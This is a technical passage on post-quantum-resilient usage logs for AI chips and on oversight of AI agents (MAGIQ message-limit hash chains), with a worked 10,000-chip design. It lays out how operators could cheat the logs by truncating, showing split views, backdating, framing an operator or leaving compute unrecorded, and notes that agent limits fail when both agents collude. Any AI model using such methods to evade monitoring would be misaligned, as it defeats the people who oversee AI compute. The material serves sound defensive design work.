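Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, studied what a quantum attacker could do to records that closely resemble usage log entries. Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, keeps these records for AI systems in medicine and drug development. Each AI job leaves a record with a signature and eight 32-byte hashes, including hashes of the model, code, input and output, but no operation count.

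To make a record, the system joins the eight hashes into a string x, computes m = H(x) and signs m to get the signature σ. The record is the pair (x, σ). A hash chain that starts from zero links the records.

Kao defines three properties, each for an attacker who has a quantum computer and can request genuine records for events of their choice:

- **Q-Audit Integrity:** the attacker can't produce a valid record that the system did not issue.
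- **Q-Binding:** the attacker can't produce one record that is valid for two different events.
- **Q-Non-Equivocation:** the attacker can't produce two different logs that are both valid and have the same head.

The theorem for Q-Audit Integrity assumes that the hash function is collision-resistant and that a quantum attacker can't forge a signature on any new message. The theorems for the other two properties assume only collision resistance. If someone broke the signature scheme, whether classical or ML-DSA, the log would therefore lose Q-Audit Integrity but keep the other two properties.

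Q-Non-Equivocation offers less protection against a split view than its name suggests. An operator who shows two people different logs will normally show them different heads too, and Kao leaves auditors to compare them. Kao also assumes that the signing key sits in trusted hardware and that the system generates records honestly, but the operator, who is the most likely cheat in a usage log, might feed that system false events.

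The proofs have two small gaps. In the first theorem, a second valid signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery, but the theorem assumes only that an attacker can't forge signatures on new messages. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, although an attacker would gain only a second signature on a true record. The third proof doesn't correctly cover logs of different lengths, where the longer chain could in principle return to the starting value of zero. Excluding that case requires preimage resistance, which SHA-256 also offers.

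Kao describes three ways to migrate existing logs: add a post-quantum signature to each new record, re-sign every old record inside trusted hardware, or put old records into Merkle trees and sign only the roots. The last two resemble renewal under RFC 4998 but involve no outside authority, so there is no independent evidence of when the operator re-signed. An operator could alter its old records in 2033, sign them with a post-quantum key and claim to have signed them in 2030. Kao explicitly assumes that the log was unaltered and the process was carried out honestly, but proves no theorem about re-signing or its date. A token from a post-quantum timestamp authority on each root would provide evidence of the date.

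The case study estimates the cost of migration:

| Scheme | Signatures per second on one core | Size of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 35,000 | 320 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 5,000 | 3.6 KB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 5 | 8.1 KB |

At these speeds, re-signing ten million records would take one core about 34 minutes with ML-DSA-65 and 23 days with SLH-DSA-128s. Merkle trees remove most of this difference by reducing the number of signatures. A hundred million records in batches of 4,096 need 24,415 signatures, which take five seconds with ML-DSA-65 and about 80 minutes with SLH-DSA-128s, plus the time to hash the records.

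Kao measured only the existing system, which uses classical signatures and produced 280,000 records a second on 16 cores. Kao took the post-quantum speeds from other researchers' benchmarks and calculated the migration times from them. Kao calls the figures illustrative and has not released the code needed to repeat the measurements, because of pending patents and commercial contracts.

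## Logs authenticated with secret keys

Instead of signing its entries, a logging device can authenticate them with a secret key that it shares with the inspectorate. A quantum computer then has no public key to attack. But because the inspectorate also has the key, it could have written the log itself, so the log may not convince anyone else.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only the holders of a secret key can compute. The sender computes a short tag from the key K and the message m. The recipient, who also has K, computes the tag again and compares. The usual kind, HMAC, nests one hash inside another:

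MAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) || H((K ⊕ b) || m))

Here a and b are fixed constants, and ⊕ flips the bits of K wherever the constant has a 1. The nesting is necessary because, with SHA-256, anyone who saw the simpler tag H(K || m) could compute the tag of a longer message that starts with m.

A forger who has collected messages and tags still has to search for K. With a 256-bit key, Grover's search is as infeasible as it is for a SHA-256 preimage. Even a 128-bit key would take one quantum computer almost 600 years to find at a billion rounds a second. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a design for governing AI agents, therefore includes HMAC with SHA-256 among its post-quantum tools. A tag takes up 32 bytes, far less than a post-quantum signature.

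### Erasing each key after use

If a chip tagged every log entry with the same key, anyone who extracted the key could rewrite the whole log. In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed a logger that replaces its key each period with a new one, computed by a one-way function, and erases the old one. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits them with first defining the goal that someone who steals the current key still can't alter entries tagged with earlier keys. Bellare and Yee's logger also ends each period with an entry stating how many entries the period contains.

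Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, changed the key after every entry and added a hash chain. They restated the method a year later in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Three hourly entries for GPU-0417 would produce the following log, if the inspectorate and the chip both start with K₁:

```
entry   chain               tag                next key      erased
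e₁      h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁)    t₁ = MAC(K₁, h₁)   K₂ = H(K₁)    K₁
e₂      h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂)    t₂ = MAC(K₂, h₂)   K₃ = H(K₂)    K₂
e₃      h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃)    t₃ = MAC(K₃, h₃)   K₄ = H(K₃)    K₃
```

An operator who opens the chip after the third entry finds the entries, the hashes, the tags and K₄. They can replace e₂ with e₂′ and recompute the chain, but they need K₂ and K₃ to compute the new tags. Getting K₃ from K₄ requires finding a preimage, as does getting K₂ from K₃. The inspectorate computes both keys from K₁ and finds that t₂ and t₃ don't match the altered chain. The operator can rewrite e₃ with a valid tag only if they get in before the chip has erased K₃.

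Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from that entry's MAC key by hashing. The inspectorate can give a customer the encryption keys for the hours the customer rented. The customer can then read those entries but can't forge any.

This scheme protects only entries made before the break-in, and Schneier and Kelsey stress that no method can protect later ones. Their typical attacker is an intruder who takes over an honest machine, but the operator of a usage log may control the machine from the start. If the logger is an ordinary program on the operator's server, the operator can copy K₁ before it is erased. Erasing keys therefore helps only when the logger sits in hardware that the operator can't break into straight away. Someone who cracks GPU-0417 in 2029 can then falsify its log from 2029 onwards, but not its entries from 2027.

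The first key also has to reach the inspectorate in secret. In Schneier and Kelsey's standard procedure, the logging machine generates the key and sends it over the network, encrypted with a public-key algorithm such as RSA. An operator who recorded that message could decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, compute every key in the log and rewrite the whole log with correct tags. To prevent this, a usage log would need to use ML-KEM for this step, or an inspector would have to load the key in person. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variant in which a courier carries the start-up messages on diskettes.

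### Cutting off the end of a log

The operator could delete e₃, h₃ and t₃ instead of changing e₃. This would leave a valid log with two entries. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and it suits an intruder because the newest entries are the most likely to record the break-in. The next entry would need a tag made with K₃, so the operator can't continue the shortened log and has to claim that logging stopped after e₂.

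That claim is believable for most computer logs, which record events at irregular times. Ma and Tsudik note that a fixed rate of entries would let the verifier work out how long the log should be, but they reject it as a burden on the machine. A usage log with one entry per chip per hour has a fixed rate anyway. Its operator would also have to explain why a chip's entries stopped, for example by reporting the chip broken.

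Ma and Tsudik found a second weakness, in how the verifier checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey's verifier checks the hash chain and only the last tag, because the last hash commits to everything before it. An operator who holds K₄ can replace e₂, recompute the chain, add a harmless fourth entry and tag it correctly with K₄. The last tag is then valid, and only a verifier who checks every tag will notice that the second entry is false.

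Their repair for both problems is a single tag for the whole log. It starts as g₁ = MAC(K₁, e₁), and each new entry updates it:

gᵢ = H(gᵢ₋₁ || MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ))

The chip keeps only the latest value and erases the earlier ones, along with the separate MACs. After three entries, the operator finds only g₃. To remove e₃, they would need g₂, which they can't recover from g₃ or compute without the erased keys. Adding a fourth entry doesn't hide a change to e₂, because g₄ still depends on the MAC of the original e₂.

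The repair fails if the operator copied the log and g₂ before the third entry, because that copy is a valid two-entry log. Ma and Tsudik have the logger write a special closing entry, so a log without one is visibly unfinished. A usage log may stay open for years, so the chip would have to keep the current tag in memory that the operator can't copy. With a single tag, the inspector also has to process the entire log to check one entry. Storing the separate MACs as well would avoid this, but without further protection the operator could combine them into a valid tag for a shorter log.

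Schneier and Kelsey suggest another defence, in which machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. In a cluster, GPU-0418 could record GPU-0417's latest hash every hour. An operator who had compromised only GPU-0417 could then no longer shorten or rewrite its log without contradicting GPU-0418's log.

Truncation has also affected journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. Journald can seal its logs with keys that change over time. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in the sealing, which they attribute to a gap between the model of the cryptography and its use in a larger system. The Linux company SUSE lists a flaw in version 253 of systemd, the software that includes journald. An attacker could truncate a sealed log and then resume sealing,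 and the integrity check would report no error. SUSE rates the flaw low in severity, and systemd's developers reportedly denied that it was a vulnerability.

### When the verifier could have forged the log

An inspectorate that holds K₁ can compute a correct tag for any log. This does no harm when the inspectorate is deciding for itself, because it knows that it didn't forge the log, so a valid tag must have come from the chip or from someone who stole the key. But if it shows a court a log recording that GPU-0417 trained a forbidden model, the operator can answer that the inspectorate invented the entries, and no calculation can show who is right. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song et al., 2005) describes the same problem in broadcasting, where any receiver with the key can impersonate the sender to the others.

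Once a quantum computer can forge a classical signature, a court can no longer rely on the signature to tell who produced a record. A MAC has a similar weakness, because anyone who holds the key can produce a valid tag, but it does limit the possible forgers to the key holders. This may not help much under a treaty, where the key holders would be the accuser and the accused.

Ma and Tsudik's design reduces the risk that someone who can check the log will forge it, but doesn't eliminate that risk. The logger maintains two tags under separate keys, and auditors receive one key while a trusted server holds both. An auditor who rewrites the log can forge only one of the tags, so the server can detect the change. Nobody can detect a forgery by the server itself. A chip could also share a different key with each of ten governments and attach ten tags to every head, 320 bytes in all. Each government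 could then check the log without trusting the other nine. A court without a key would still have to trust the governments' account, unless the operator had published the head before the dispute.

Public-key versions let anyone check the log while only the logger can write it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separated the two roles this way, and Ma and Tsudik tested three such schemes of their own. But these designs use signatures again, and Shor's algorithm would break all three of Ma and Tsudik's schemes, even if the logger erased its old private keys promptly.

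### TESLA and keys that everyone learns later

TESLA lets anyone check a MAC without being able to forge it in time, because the sender reveals each key only after a delay. For a usage log it could work as follows:

1. The chip picks a random last key kₙ and hashes it repeatedly, so that each kᵢ₋₁ = F(kᵢ), until it reaches k₀. F is a one-way function.
2. Everyone who wants to check the log receives k₀.
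3. In hour i, the chip sends out the log's head with a tag. The tag's key comes from kᵢ through a second one-way function, so that no key serves two purposes.
4. Some hours later, the chip reveals kᵢ. Anyone can check that F(kᵢ) equals kᵢ₋₁, and then check the tag.

In TESLA, a revealed key can be used to compute only earlier keys, which are already public. If a message containing a key is lost, the receiver can therefore compute that key from the next one. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, anyone who has one key can compute all the later ones, so each key must stay secret.

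A tag is evidence only if it arrives before its key becomes public, so the receiver must know how far the chip's clock might be ahead of its own. Suppose the chip tags a head between 15:00 and 16:00 and reveals the key at 17:00, and its clock may be up to five minutes ahead. The key could then be public from 16:55 on the inspectorate's clock, so the inspectorate can accept a tag that arrives at 16:50 but must reject one that arrives at 16:58. Perrig and colleagues want the messages that synchronise the clocks to be authenticated too, since an attacker who slowed the receiver's clock could make late forgeries appear to arrive on time. In a data centre the chip's clock also needs protection, because an operator who set it forward could make the chip reveal its keys early and then use them to tag false heads.

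The scheme also requires an authentic k₀. Perrig and colleagues expect the sender to sign it. If that signature were classical, anyone who could forge it could start their own key chain under the name GPU-0417. The manufacturer could instead record k₀ when it makes the chip and enter it in a chip directory such as the one Shavit proposed. The k₀ values for a million chips would take up 32 megabytes. The chip should generate kₙ internally, because a manufacturer who knew it could forge every tag. Hourly keys for ten years require a chain of 87,600 keys, but a method that Perrig and colleagues cite lets the chip store only about 17 at a time.

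TESLA lets everyone who was listening at the time verify a message's origin, but Perrig and colleagues state that a receiver can't prove that origin to a third party. Once the chip reveals the key at 17:00, anyone can compute a valid tag for any head from that hour. The tag proves nothing to an inspector who first sees it in 2040, unless a published head shows that the tag existed before the chip revealed the key. The chip would therefore have to withhold each key until the operator had published the head, as in Truu's scheme.

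### Hash chains as message counters in MAGIQ

MAGIQ uses a chain of revealed hashes to limit what AI agents may do. A user decides which other agents their agent may contact, how many sessions it may hold, how many messages it may send in each session and how long it may stay active. To allow three messages, the agent picks a starting value s₀ and hashes it three times to reach s₃, and the user signs s₃ and the number 3. The agent's first message reveals s₂, the second s₁ and the third s₀. The recipient hashes each value once to check it, and after the third message the agent has none left to reveal. Every hash also covers the session and the recipient's name, so the agent can't reuse the chain in another session or with another recipient. When one agent coordinates several others, the user signs a single Merkle root over the ends of all the chains.

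The signatures on the chains are hash-based, and Avizheh and colleagues used XMSS in their tests. Generating a user's keys, which happens only once, took 36 seconds. Starting a session transferred about 89 kilobytes, 42 times as much as in an earlier system with classical cryptography. After that, each agent took 0.03 milliseconds per message. In total, the protocol added 0.176 seconds to two-agent tasks that lasted between 8 and 32 seconds.

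A similar chain could meter a chip's computation. A regulator might sign a chain of 10,000 values, and the chip would reveal one for every 10^21 operations, up to a total of 10^25. Once the regulator had seen the 4,000th value, the operator could no longer claim a lower count. The values would not show which model the chip had trained, and the chip's hardware would have to prevent it from computing without revealing them.

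MAGIQ would also not prevent a verifier from forging records. In the protocol Avizheh and colleagues describe, only a MAC ties each revealed value to the content of its message, and both agents know the key. The recipient could therefore attach the value to a different message and compute a matching tag, although the paper states that anyone can verify which agent sent a message.

The limits hold only if at least one of the two agents is honest, because one agent has to refuse to continue when the other's chain runs out. A customer and a cloud provider could check each other, since the customer wants a low bill and the provider wants a high one. In a secret training run, all the chips belong to the same operator and exchange data only with one another, so neither party to an exchange has a reason to object.

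## A worked usage log for 10,000 chips after the signatures fail

We can compare the designs by running them all on one hypothetical log, in which a company operates 10,000 AI chips and each chip writes one usage entry a minute. We can check the log against figures from real clusters. The scale is suitable because Baker and colleagues aim their verification methods at uses of thousands of chips for several months.

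### One entry per chip per minute

Each 88-byte entry contains 24 bytes for the chip's number, the time, the operation count and the number format of the calculations, 32 bytes for the hash of the latest weight snapshot, and 32 bytes for a random number called a salt. The cluster writes 14.4 million entries a day, or 1.27 gigabytes. A day's entries fit into a Merkle tree with 24 levels, so an inclusion proof has at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The operator starts a new tree every midnight, with the last head of the old tree as its first entry. Existing witness software is designed for a single growing tree, which after ten years would have 36 levels and proofs of up to 1,152 bytes.

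The usage log grows by less than one megabyte a minute, far less than real clusters already record. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Tencent ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The system records every kernel, a small program that a GPU typically finishes within milliseconds. Each GPU runs 10,000 to 100,000 kernels a minute, and a cluster of that size produces 6 to 60 gigabytes of raw traces a minute.

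Simpler monitoring also runs more often than once a minute. The 504-GPU training cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) collects about 750 different measurements every 30 seconds. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings from 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. The data came to 162 gigabytes, about 80 bytes per GPU per second, and collecting it put almost no load on the servers. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) used ten readings a second, the most that Nvidia's monitoring software allows.

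Monitoring can still slow training down if the chips have to wait for it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs that produced nearly six million messages in each training step. Combining them inside the training loop would have roughly doubled the length of each step, while sending them to a separate server added about a tenth of a second. A usage log should likewise collect its entries in the background.

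The log receives 167 entries a second. Two transparency.dev posts give figures for comparison. *Introducing TesseraCT* puts the load on existing certificate logs at roughly 300 entries a second, and *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports more than 10,000 a second on an ordinary file system. Tessera could therefore just about handle an entry from every chip every second.

The operation count is harder to get right than the volume of data. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate how hard Nvidia GPUs are working from two readings on the chip, which they collect every 30 seconds. One is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are busy. The other is the clock speed. For one minute, this gives

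operations ≈ busy share × (clock speed / top speed) × peak rate × 60 seconds

If an H100's tensor cores are busy for 44 per cent of cycles at 91 per cent of top speed, the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The entry then shows about 2.4 × 10^16 operations.

The busy share doesn't depend on the number format, but an H100 can do twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An operator who trained in 8-bit and declared 16-bit would halve the recorded operation count, so the entry includes the format and an inspector has to verify it.

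Training software produces its own estimates, and these can be badly wrong even when nobody is cheating. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent of peak, while the chip readings indicated 26 per cent. The software used sizes for parts of the model that were too large, and it reported 18 per cent once this was corrected. Across 608 jobs, the two measures correlated at only 0.53, which rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues left out 82 jobs with such errors. In the groups of jobs that used 768 GPUs or more, the average gap was under five percentage points, which is encouraging because a regulator would care most about large runs.

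### Sign heads, not entries

The amount of signature data depends mostly on what the signatures cover:

| What the signatures cover | Scheme | Signatures a day | Size a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | ML-DSA-44 | 14.4 million | 35 GB |
| The tip of each chip's hash chain, hourly | ML-DSA-44 | 240,000 | 580 MB |
| The cluster's head, hourly, from five witnesses | ML-DSA-44 | 120 | 290 kB |
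| The cluster's head, hourly, from five witnesses | SLH-DSA-128s | 120 | 940 kB |

If every entry were signed, the signatures would take up 27 times as much space as the entries. Hash-based signatures would take up even more. With SLH-DSA-128s, they would add 113 gigabytes a day, and producing them would keep 33 processor cores busy all day, since NIST gives about 0.2 seconds for one signature.

The operator should therefore sign tree heads rather than individual entries. A 768-byte inclusion proof then ties an entry to a signed head, and it is less than a third as long as an ML-DSA-44 signature. The drawback is that the newest entries are not covered by a signature until the next hourly head. The draft internet standard *SLH-DSA-MTL-DNSSEC* (2026) takes the same approach to domain-name records. It uses a tree-based method to authenticate a growing series of messages, with SLH-DSA as the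 underlying signature.

### Six cheats after classical signatures fail

Suppose the log starts on 3 November 2027, and from 1 March 2032 an adversary can forge every classical signature. The adversary may be the operator or an outsider who has copied the log, a strategy that Kao calls "harvest-now, forge-later". In 2035 an inspector with no earlier copies of the heads checks the log. The five designs are as follows:

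- **Signed chain:** each chip signs the tip of its hash chain every hour with an elliptic-curve key that the operator can't extract.
- **Classical cosignatures:** the operator signs the cluster's head every hour, and the inspector requires cosignatures from four of five witnesses. All of them use Ed25519.
- **ML-DSA cosignatures:** the same arrangement with ML-DSA-44.
- **Published heads:** the operator prints each day's last head under its own name in one newspaper, which the rules specify in advance.
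- **Secret keys:** each chip tags every entry with a new key and erases the old one. Inspectors loaded the first keys in person, and nobody could open the chips before 2032.

In the table, a cheat "works" if it gets past the design's ordinary check.

| Cheat | Signed chain | Classical cosignatures | ML-DSA cosignatures | Published heads | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an old entry | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
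| Cutting off the end | Works | Works | Fails, except for the last hour | Fails, except for the last day | Fails |
| Showing people different heads | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Works on people without a key |
| Backdating a substitute log | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Framing an honest operator | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Works for key holders |
| Leaving computing unrecorded | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |

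The first two designs have the same results because forging a witness's Ed25519 signature is no harder than forging a chip's. They would differ if the inspector went beyond the ordinary check and collected the witnesses' latest heads in person. Those heads could expose the first four cheats and clear a framed operator. The signed chain doesn't require any outside party to keep anything the inspector could ask for.

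An operator could delete the last six hours of the log, but every chip must record an entry each minute, so 360 entries per chip would be missing. With a classically signed chain, the operator can fill the gap with invented entries and forge the chips' signatures. With ML-DSA cosignatures, the operator could present a genuine head from before the gap and claim that it is the newest. The inspector can prevent this by requiring a cosignature with a recent time, because the witness states in it that the head was the largest it had seen at that time. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* also lets a witness set the time to zero and make no such statement, and the inspector should reject those cosignatures. The operator can still change entries made since the last published head, up to 600,000 with hourly publication or 14.4 million with daily publication.

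With secret keys, the operator can't recreate the missing minutes and has to claim that the chip was switched off.

If four of five cosignatures are required, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses to show different tree heads to different parties. In the secret-key design, each chip tags only one log, so the operator can't give the inspectorate a second one. A customer without a key can't check the tags, so the operator can show that customer any log.

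A backdated substitute log would match the published heads only if the operator had printed that log's heads in 2027. In the secret-key design, the operator would need keys that the chips erased years ago to make the substitute.

An outsider could frame the operator by forging its classical signature on a false head for three o'clock last Tuesday. The head printed for Tuesday fixes the correct root for every hour of that day, so the operator can show that the false head was never in the published log, but not that it never signed it. The table therefore assumes a rule that only published heads count as evidence. The rule protects an honest operator, but it also prevents a customer who did receive a false head from the operator from using it as evidence. With secret keys that it also holds, the inspectorate can compute any tag, so it can frame the operator without a quantum computer.

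No log design can stop an operator from running work without recording it, because the evidence has to come from outside the log. Normal cluster behaviour can also hide such work. Pedersen and colleagues found that training on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20 per cent of peak over two weeks, so a low operation count isn't suspicious in itself. Lei and colleagues measured about 110 watts from an idle GPU with a program loaded, against 35 watts with no program, so a power reading well above the minimum doesn't disprove an entry that shows no operations. Records can also be missing for ordinary reasons. In the cluster behind *OmniPilot* (2026), a tool for planning AI workloads, about 8 per cent of jobs have no usage statistics. If a usage log had gaps at that rate, the operator could hide the full-time work of 800 chips in them.

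### When ML-DSA fails too

If ML-DSA became forgeable as well, only the column for ML-DSA cosignatures would change. Its results would become the same as those for classical cosignatures, and an inspector would again have to visit the witnesses to see their files. The last two columns would stay as they are, provided that neither design relies on a lattice somewhere less visible:

- An inspector who reads the newspaper on its website relies on the website's signature. Paper copies in a library avoid this.
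- If the inspectorate sent the first secret keys over a network using ML-KEM, an attack on structured lattices might reveal them too, and with them every later key.
- If the chips accept firmware with an ML-DSA signature, the operator could install a logger that writes false entries with correct tags. Older entries would be safe, but new ones would not.

The witnesses could also keep their column intact by adding hash-based signatures, which would add 940 kilobytes a day. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes versions of the hash-based scheme SLH-DSA with shorter signatures, but each key can sign at most 2^24 times. A witness that signs one head an hour would take about 1,900 years to reach that limit, while a single key that signed every entry in the log would reach it in 28 hours.

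Shorter signatures matter more if the chips have to sign for themselves. With SLH-DSA-128s, hourly signatures from 10,000 chips would total 1.9 gigabytes a day, more than the log entries themselves. *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) specifies significantly smaller signatures for LMS, but to use them each chip would have to keep a reliable count of the one-time keys it had used.

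### A combined design and its cost

The designs have different weaknesses, so a log can combine them:

1. Each chip hashes its entry with a salt every minute, tags the hash with its current secret key and erases that key.
2. The operator puts the hashes into the cluster's tree and signs the head every hour, with both ML-DSA-44 and SLH-DSA-128s.
3. Five witnesses check the head and cosign it with both schemes. The inspector requires four witnesses and both signatures from each.
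4. Each witness keeps every hourly head, not only the latest.
5. The operator prints the day's last head in the agreed newspaper.

The tags prevent the operator from inventing entries for a chip, even within the last hour. The witnesses and the newspaper prevent the inspectorate from misusing its keys, because a log invented later wouldn't match the heads that others hold. The cosignatures protect the hours between printed heads. If classical signatures and ML-DSA both failed, the hash-based signatures would still be valid and the first five cheats would still fail, though the sixth would work as before.

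| Data | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with their salts | 1.27 GB | 463 GB |
| Leaf hashes | 461 MB | 168 GB |
| Tags for one inspectorate | 461 MB | 168 GB |
| Signatures from the operator and five witnesses | 1.5 MB | 540 MB |
| Heads in one witness's files | 1.2 kB | 420 kB |

The total is about 2.2 gigabytes a day. A cluster like Tencent's produces that much raw trace data in 22 seconds or less. Ten years of the log would take up eight terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The model weights need much more room, since a single 500-gigabyte weights file is larger than a year of entries. The operator has to keep that file to show what a hash in the log stands for. Beyond storage, the system mostly takes people's time, because five organisations have to run witnesses and inspectors have to visit.

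The heads take up little storage, so the choice of who keeps them depends on trust. The witnesses and the inspectorate should keep the hourly heads, and libraries will keep the printed ones. At least one keeper should have no reason to help the operator, and at least one should have no reason to help the inspectorate. Under a treaty, each side could appoint two witnesses, and the two sides could agree on a neutral fifth. If four cosignatures were required, neither side's two witnesses could approve a split view on their own. They could do so with the neutral witness's help if the operator showed each of the other side's witnesses a different head, so each side's two witnesses should regularly compare heads. Either side could also stop the log by withdrawing both its witnesses, so the treaty would have to treat that as a violation. The operator should also keep copies in case it has to defend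 itself.

### Hiding the entries

The witnesses never see the entries, but a monitor or a foreign government might receive the leaf hashes to check the tree. Without salts, the recipient could guess many entries. Testing every combination of a thousand public models and 600 rounded operation counts takes 600,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in less than a second.

The chip therefore computes each leaf as

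L = H(0 || s || e)

where e is the entry and s is its salt, 32 random bytes. A guesser now has to guess the salt too. To open an entry for an inspector, the operator hands over e, s and the inclusion proof, 856 bytes in all. A random sample of 459 entries takes less than 400 kilobytes, and the other 14.4 million stay hidden. *OmniPilot* hides the names of a cluster's users in a similar way, by storing them as salted hashes. In a usage log, each entry needs its own salt, because a shared one would expose all the other entries as soon as the operator opened the first.

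Salts make it easier for a dishonest operator to look for two entries with the same hash. The operator needs to vary some part of an entry freely, and any salt value looks normal. This search is still impractical with SHA-256, but a designer can stop the operator from choosing salts by having the chip generate each one from a key that the operator can't read or choose.

### First contact with the chip

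The combined design is weakest when the inspectorate and GPU-0417 first share a key. Someone has to establish that the key is inside a genuine chip, not in a program on the operator's server that imitates one. Hashes can't establish this, because an imitation can compute them just as well. If the inspectorate shares a key with an imitation, all of the imitation's tags will be correct.

The inspectorate could load the keys at the factory and follow each chip to its owner. It could also send inspectors to the data centre, which would take one person about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, at two minutes a chip. The cheapest way is to load the keys over the network, using a certificate from the manufacturer to identify each chip. That method again relies on signatures, and if they are classical, the operator can enrol imitation chips from March 2032 onwards. It also relies on the chip's physical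 security. Ansari finds that the technology cloud companies use to verify hardware remotely still falls well short of what is needed against a state with physical access to the chips, although the gap is narrowing.

Operators replace chips that fail, so the inspectorate will still be enrolling new chips, each with its own first contact, after the signatures have failed. An inspector also needs authentic copies of the witnesses' public keys before checking any cosignature. There are only ten of these keys, two for each witness, so an inspector can carry their hashes on a sheet of paper.

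The chips' part of the design needs new hardware. Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no sealed logging. The tree, the witnesses and the printed heads don't depend on the chip, so an operator could add them now to the monitoring data it already collects, though that data could still be false.
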